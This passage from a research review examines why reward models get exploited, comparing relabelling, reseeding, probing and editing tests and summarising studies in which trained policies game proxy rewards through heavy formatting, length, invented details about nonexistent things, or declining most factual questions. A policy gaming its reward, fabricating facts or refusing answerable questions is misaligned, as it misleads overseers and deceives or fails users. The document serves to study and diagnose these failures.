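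The feature selection method is partly circular. A step counted as an exploit only if it had a high score, so the method could have selected features that merely accompany high scores. It would not be surprising if adjusting such a feature lowered the score. The small effect on other steps is some evidence against this explanation, since many correct steps also have high scores. A cleaner design would compare wrong steps with correct steps that have the same score, then measure the effect on steps not used to select the features.

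There is also a technical problem with the edit. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that decoding the edited features discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The change in score then combines the effect of the edit with the effect of the missing information. To avoid this, researchers can add only the intended change to the original activations:

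h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where z′ contains the edited feature values. Song and colleagues used the decoded version. Their random edits went through the same process and had little effect, so the missing information probably did not produce the main result.

The meaning of the selected features is less clear. In one layer, about 3,600 features were active on average, compared with 64 in SAFER. The activations at that layer contain only 4,096 numbers, so this description is not very sparse, and a single feature may not match a single concept. Song and colleagues attribute the exploits to stylistic patterns that labellers tend to reward. But one of the two reward models learned from automatic labels, which depended on whether a step could lead to the correct final answer. A wrong step could get a good label if later steps corrected it, even without any preference for style.

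### When a probe or an edit misleads

One objection to probing is that a pretrained network can hold a concept that the score ignores. This seems likely for factual accuracy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites several studies in which the truth could be read from a language model's activations even though its output was false. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false claims from the activations of Gemma, which had not been turned into a reward model. The probes were good enough to serve as rewards for training. That training, together with a system that monitored and corrected the answers, made false claims 58% less likely.

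A reward model built from such a network could therefore pass a probe test for accuracy just because of its pretraining. Comparing it with the base model helps show whether preference training made the concept easier to decode, but only an edit can show whether the score depends on that concept.

A failed probe is also weak evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that such a failure shows only that a linear probe could not decode the property at the chosen point. Researchers can try other layers or a larger probe, but a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the text, whether or not the network has already computed it. Inactive features in a sparse autoencoder are weak evidence too. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that one concept can be split across several features, or a specialised feature can take over part of a general one. Removing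 a feature may also have no effect because the network can reach the same result another way.

A successful edit can mislead too, because it may change the score by a route the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three activations. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third activations, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first activation distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second would change the output if edited, but it is zero for both inputs. The third produces the whole difference in output.

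Now suppose researchers choose a direction that combines the first two activations equally and copy A's position along it into B. B's activations become (1, 1, 0), and its output changes from 0 to 1, the same as A's. The edit left the third activation unchanged, even though it appears to have found how the network distinguishes the inputs. It worked by using a difference in an activation that the output ignores to turn on one that is normally inactive.

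Researchers can detect this by copying each activation separately. Copying only the first or only the second leaves B's output at 0, while copying only the third changes it to 1. In a real reward model, they would have to split a direction into parts without knowing which parts matter. They can at least check whether the edited activations resemble naturally occurring ones.

Exploits pose a further problem because a feature can change its role in unfamiliar text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat conversations. It did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Text produced by heavy optimisation may be even less familiar, so evidence from ordinary outputs cannot replace a test on the exploits.

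One way to run that test is to use the same exploits throughout. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) does something similar with policies. The researchers sorted a fixed set of solutions by proxy and gold reward and recorded the activations of each version of the policy on them, so changes in the activations could come only from changes in the policy. With a reward model, researchers could save a set of exploits, retrain the model on corrected labels, and apply the probe and the edit before and after. They would need both the original probe and a newly trained one, because training can preserve a concept while changing its direction. If the score on the exploits fell but neither probe's classifications changed, retraining probably altered how the concept affects the score rather than how the network represents it.

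## Reading several designs together

Each of these experiments can produce a result that fits more than one explanation, so researchers need to combine them. They also have to consider a third explanation, poor coverage, where every label is correct but several rules fit the data, and the reward model learned one that fails on outputs the data doesn't cover. The feeding robot's rule is an example.

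The table shows what each explanation predicts. The semantic column assumes that the labellers rewarded the wrong property. An asterisk marks a prediction that matches at least one other in the same row.

| Test | Semantic failure | Structural failure | Poor coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels on the same pairs | Exploits become rare | Exploits persist* | Exploits persist* |
| Add correct labels for known exploits | Those exploits disappear* | Those exploits disappear* | Those exploits disappear* |
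| Retrain with a new fine-tuning seed | Most of the excess reward survives* | Little survives | Most survives, if the copies extrapolate alike* |
| Replace reinforcement learning with best-of-n | Exploits appear even at small n | Exploits appear only if the original model produces them often enough* | Exploits appear only if the original model produces them often enough* |
| Probe the exploits for the intended property | The probe may classify them correctly* | The probe may classify them correctly* | The probe may classify them correctly* |
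| Edit that property in ordinary outputs | Scores hardly change | Scores change a lot* | Scores change a lot* |

No single test distinguishes between semantic failure, structural failure and poor coverage, but two tests together can. Retraining on corrected labels separates semantic failure from the other two, and retraining with a new seed does the same for structural failure. If exploits persist after relabelling and still receive excess reward with a new seed, poor coverage is the most likely explanation. A preference inherited from the base model would give the same two results, so at least one of the retrained copies should start from a different base model.

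The columns describe pure cases. A reward model that gives weight to length because it cannot measure quality exactly, as in Fokoué's simulation, would behave mostly as the last column predicts, even though the property it rewards is easy to name.

### A study with several controls

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* varies both the base model and the optimiser while controlling for much else. Its policies and proxies have 1 to 2 billion parameters. All the proxies are trained on one pool of about 111,500 pairs labelled by the gold reward, so labels that reward the wrong property cannot explain their failures.

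For reinforcement learning, the researchers used one proxy built on Qwen and one built on Llama, matched at 0.798 accuracy. They trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy, with three random seeds per combination. The gold reward is the average score from the two gold models described earlier, which outside judges checked.

Economists use the word "rent" for income that someone gains without producing anything of value. The researchers apply it to proxy reward that the gold reward does not back. They put both rewards on a common scale, where one point is a standard deviation among the original policies' outputs, and calculate

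unbacked share = 1 − (rise in gold reward / rise in proxy reward).

If the proxy reward rises by 2 points and the gold reward by 1, half of the proxy gain is unbacked by the gold reward. A negative unbacked share means the gold reward rose more than the proxy reward.

| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n, KL divergence 4 | Reinforcement learning, KL divergence 4 | Reinforcement learning, end of training |
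|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

Noise alone would produce some unbacked gain, through the regressional effect described earlier. If both rewards are normally distributed on this common scale with correlation c, the unbacked share is 1 − c. These proxies correlate with the gold reward at about 0.71, so the expected unbacked share is about 29%, close to the best-of-n results.

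More data of the same kind also reduced the unbacked share. In a separate set of best-of-64 comparisons, it averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 17% for those trained on 80,000. The best-of-n results therefore look like those of an imprecise reward model and give little reason to suspect a wrong goal.

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning was not consistently worse than best-of-n. It then continued to much higher KL divergences, ending between 112 and 261, and the unbacked share rose well above what the noise calculation predicts. The gold reward levelled off but hardly fell, ending at most 0.10 points below its peak.

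### Removing one behaviour at a time

To find out what the proxies were rewarding, the researchers looked for pairs of responses with nearly equal gold rewards but very different proxy rewards. A language model described how the two responses in each of 228 such pairs differed. The responses with higher proxy rewards tended to have more formatting, bulleted key points, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of outside resources.

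Eight programs then each remove one behaviour from a response and leave the remaining text unchanged. One strips out formatting, and another deletes concluding summaries. Scoring the response before and after the removal shows how much unbacked reward the behaviour added. If a policy gained 1 point of unbacked reward on average, and removing formatting takes away 0.35 points, formatting accounts for 35% of the gain.

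That result was for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy. Formatting accounted for 8% for the Llama policy trained against the same proxy, at most 4% for policies trained against the Llama proxy, and none under best-of-n.

In the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, the contribution of formatting was negative (−20%) at step 100 and reached 35% only at step 600. This timing is consistent with poor coverage. The proxy may have scored ordinary amounts of formatting acceptably but overrated heavier formatting, which the policy reached gradually.

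Applying all eight programs in sequence removed 6% to 30% of the unbacked gain, depending on the policy and proxy. The total can be lower than the figure for formatting alone because some behaviours reduce the unbacked gain. In most combinations, for instance, concluding summaries raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward.

Longer responses accounted for another 14–30%. This estimate is only a correlation, from comparing responses of different lengths to the same prompt, and it partly overlaps with formatting. Adding the two figures for each combination as though they did not overlap still leaves 48–74% of the unbacked gain unexplained.

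### Inventing answers and avoiding them

A program that deletes bullet points cannot make an answer with an invented fact honest, so the researchers tested for dishonest answers separately. They asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things, and also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
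|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Both policies usually invented details before reinforcement learning, and training against the Qwen proxy strengthened that tendency. Training against the Llama proxy changed them much more. They stopped inventing most details, but they also stopped answering real questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

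The best evidence for a semantic failure comes from the policies' outputs before reinforcement learning. The Qwen proxy scored invented details in those outputs 0.46 to 0.73 points above honest admissions of uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 points below. The proxy therefore misranked ordinary outputs in a way a person can easily describe. Since the gold reward supplied the labels, the proxy must have learned this preference from correct labels or inherited it from its base model.

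The Llama proxy's result is harder to explain. Before training, the proxy scored the Llama policy's invented details 0.56 points above that policy's honest admissions, yet training against it reduced invention from 95% to 30%. Perhaps it scored advice on how to look up the answer higher than either.

Both proxies also scored an answer about the same whether or not it repeated a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold reward was much lower when it did. Reinforcement learning did not make the policies repeat wrong suggestions more often, so they did not learn to exploit this fault.

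The reinforcement learning runs used only one proxy from each family, so we cannot tell whether a Qwen proxy trained from a different seed would also have favoured invented details. The Qwen proxy was trained on 3,000 pairs and the Llama proxy on 20,000 to make their accuracy match. Either the base model or the amount of data could therefore explain why their policies behaved so differently.

### An invented case

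Suppose researchers run all four kinds of test on one reward model and get these invented results:

- After reinforcement learning, 40% of the policy's outputs are exploits.
- After the researchers correct the labels on the same pairs, retrain the reward model and repeat reinforcement learning, 37% are exploits.
- Best-of-256 with the original reward model selects an exploit on 5% of prompts.
- Reward models retrained from new fine-tuning seeds keep an average of 20% of the exploits' excess reward.
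- A probe for quality correctly classifies 90% of the exploits as bad.

A structural failure is the most likely explanation. Correcting the labels hardly helped, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause. Most of the excess reward also depended on the seed.

The best-of-256 result adds little. If an exploit always scores highest when it appears, a 5% selection rate means that about one in 5,000 of the original model's outputs is an exploit. A semantic failure would normally show up more often in ordinary outputs, but poor coverage could produce the same figure. The researchers can test the calculation with best-of-10,000, which should select an exploit on about 87% of prompts if exploits are equally common on every prompt.

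The probe result adds even less evidence, because a pretrained network can represent quality even if the score doesn't depend on it. The probe might also classify any strange text as bad, so the researchers should test it on unusual but good outputs.

Poor coverage is still possible, because copies trained from different seeds may have learned different rules. The 20% average would then come mainly from one copy in five that keeps all the excess reward, and that copy should also overrate newly written outputs with the same property.

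The researchers can also score the original exploits with the relabelled reward model. If the failure is structural, retraining should have removed the excess reward from most of those exploits, and the 37% should be mainly new ones. If the original exploits still score highly, the reward model has probably learned a stable rule, and the structural explanation is less likely.

Now change the relabelling result from 37% to 8%, the surviving share from 20% to 85%, or both.

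| Exploits after relabelling | Excess reward that survives new seeds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 20% | Structural failure |
| 37% | 85% | Poor coverage, or a preference inherited from the base model |
| 8% | 20% | Scattered labelling errors that made the scores erratic |
| 8% | 85% | Semantic failure learned from wrong labels |

Random errors in the labels explain the third row better than labellers teaching the wrong goal. Correcting the labels removes the problem, which fits both explanations. But if the labellers had taught the wrong goal, the other copies would have learned the same preference from the same labels. They didn't, which is consistent with random errors because each copy can fit those differently.

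### Are the two causes really distinct?

One objection, drawn from research on adversarial examples in image classifiers, is that the semantic and structural explanations describe the same thing. In adversarial examples, the change that misleads the classifier is often too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks make the resulting errors because they have learned real patterns that people cannot see. Many researchers had previously regarded these errors as meaningless quirks.

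A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(image) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

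Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained a classifier in the usual way.
2. They changed each training image very slightly, so that the classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to people but count as a cat for the classifier.
3. They labelled the changed image with the wrong class.
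4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every image from one class was assigned to the same other class. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The second version is the harder test, because the visible content of the images consistently points to the wrong answer. These results suggest that the changes did more than exploit meaningless quirks, which should have taught the classifier nothing useful about real cats.

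For reward models, the objection is that a stray high score may come from a property that does predict people's preferences. The reward model would then have learned a rule that people did not intend, and its brittle score surface would result from that rule.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the small changes also contained weak robust features, the kind people can see. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the version with random classes, so these features can explain part of that result. On the other version it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so they don't explain the stronger result.

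The wrong labels may also have passed on what the first classifier had learned. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a classifier briefly, then kept only the training images it got wrong, unaltered and labelled with its wrong answers. A new classifier trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. Mistakes can carry information because a network that labels a horse on grass as a frog may have learned that frogs often appear against green backgrounds.

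Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that classifiers also have meaningless quirks. He searched for input changes that fool one classifier but not ten others trained from different random seeds. The table compares these changes with those from a standard search.

| | Standard search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
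| Fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs after the relabelling experiment | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The new classifier learned nothing useful from the second kind of change and instead learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had meant only that removing the quirks would not be enough. They also noted that a new classifier learned nothing from the same examples that failed to transfer to other networks, which supports using new seeds to separate the two kinds.

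Nakkiran also gave an example in which labelling errors make a network brittle. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to fool a network trained until it fitted almost every label, although a simple rule for this task would withstand changes of 0.9. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. This resembles the third row of the invented case, where scattered labelling errors lead to erratic scores.

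Later work suggests a continuum between the two kinds. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) ran original and altered images through four copies of a classifier trained from new seeds. If the copies' average output hardly changed between the two versions, the error was specific to the attacked network. Such errors were common when the search could make only tiny changes, while larger changes mostly exploited features that the copies shared. The strength of a search can therefore affect which kind of failure researchers find.

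Crawford and colleagues also shifted, flipped and slightly rotated the altered images. Examples from a standard search kept their wrong classification 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of those designed not to transfer returned to the correct classification. Researchers could test a reward model in a similar way by paraphrasing an exploit and checking whether it still scores high.

Other researchers dispute what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found them largely useless to networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn without human labels, and called them shortcuts specific to one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to overlapping directions in a network's activations, which let many small disturbances to unrelated features add up to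 one large error. In small artificial networks, more overlap made errors easier to cause. Their evidence from a full-sized image classifier is indirect, because they could not control the overlap there.

Gorton and Lewis think overlap could also explain the relabelling result. The small changes would activate a mixture of useful features, and a new network could learn from that mixture. If so, a successful relabelling experiment would not prove that the original error came from a single predictive pattern.

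### What carries over to reward models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies the idea of non-robust features to preferences. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred an answer about the signing of the Declaration of Independence. Adding a warning that the answer might be misleading, and a sentence calling the rival answer helpful and safe, reversed the ranking. The paper attributes such reversals to non-robust features. This is plausible because answers that deserve a warning are probably worse on average.

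Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment to test this. They would take pairs in which one answer is clearly better and search for small edits that make the reward model prefer the worse one. They would then label the worse answer as preferred, train a new reward model on only these edited pairs, and test it on ordinary pairs with correct labels. Accuracy above 50% would suggest that the edits contain properties that predict real preferences. If the edits exploit quirks of one network, accuracy should fall below 50%, because the new reward model would learn to prefer visibly worse answers.

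This is harder with text than with images, because readers can see any change to the wording and a small edit can change the meaning. People would have to confirm that the worse answer is still worse after the edit. Wallace's result also calls for a control that trains another reward model on unedited pairs the original model ranks wrongly.

The objection does show that failures don't divide strictly into two kinds. A brittle property that predicts preferences well will rank ordinary outputs roughly correctly, as in a structural failure, but will also persist across new seeds, as in a semantic failure. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead image classifiers on ordinary, unmodified photographs, which makes the two kinds even harder to separate.

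The tests still help researchers choose a repair. If an error persists with correct labels and new seeds, the reward model probably needs new examples in which the misleading property doesn't predict the right answer. If the error disappears with a new seed, combining the scores of several copies trained with different seeds may be enough.

### When causes interact

A reward model can have several faults at once, and changing one thing at a time may then be misleading. Suppose its labels favour confident answers and its data also contain too few long ones. These invented results show how often the policy produces exploits after each repair:

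| | Original coverage | Wider coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 40% | 36% |
| Corrected labels | 37% | 6% |

Each repair alone removes only 3 or 4 percentage points. Together they remove 34, because the policy can exploit whichever fault remains. Researchers who tried only one repair at a time would wrongly dismiss both causes, so all four combinations are worth testing when the budget allows.

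Combining two imperfect proxies can also work worse than using one, even when their faults differ and each might block exploits of the other. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the researchers trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores. The responses grew to 728 tokens on average, compared with 420 when the policy trained against the Qwen proxy alone, and judges preferred them to the original policy's responses less often (61% versus 67%).

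### How many runs are enough

In the invented case, relabelling reduced exploits from 40% to 37%. Whether this rules out wrong labels as the main cause depends mostly on the number of training runs. A thousand outputs from one policy give a precise estimate of its exploit rate, but a run with a different seed might produce quite a different rate.

Suppose the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With three runs before relabelling and three after, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is −15 to 21 points, so relabelling could have made the problem much worse or removed half of it. With ten runs of each, the interval narrows to about −5 to 11 points, which rules out a reduction of half.

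A result of "no difference" needs the same care. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested whether a policy gains more advantage over a proxy from its own family under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. The estimated effect on the unbacked share was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −7 to 13. This rules out a large extra advantage from reinforcement learning, but not a moderate one.

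Measuring a decline from the highest point on a noisy curve also overstates the decline, because the highest point is partly due to noise. In simulations where the gold reward did not fall, this method produced an average apparent fall of 0.09 standard deviations. Smoothing the curve first reduced the error to 0.02.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Researchers can set a decision rule for the relabelling test before they retrain anything. Wrong labels count as the main cause if the whole confidence interval for the reduction lies above 20 points, half of the original 40%. If the whole interval lies below 20 points, the test rules them out as the main cause. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. In the invented case, three runs of each kind would be inconclusive, and ten would rule out wrong labels as the main cause.

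The rule should also specify what counts as an exploit, which gold reward decides, and how the researchers will treat failed runs.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* includes a log of each change to the research plan and the data that the researchers had seen when they made it. For example, they had planned to study the rise and fall of the gold reward with best-of-n, but switched to reinforcement learning when best-of-n showed no such pattern up to n = 256. They label the length analysis as exploratory because they added it after seeing how little the eight programs explained, so its estimate of 14–30% needs confirmation from new runs.
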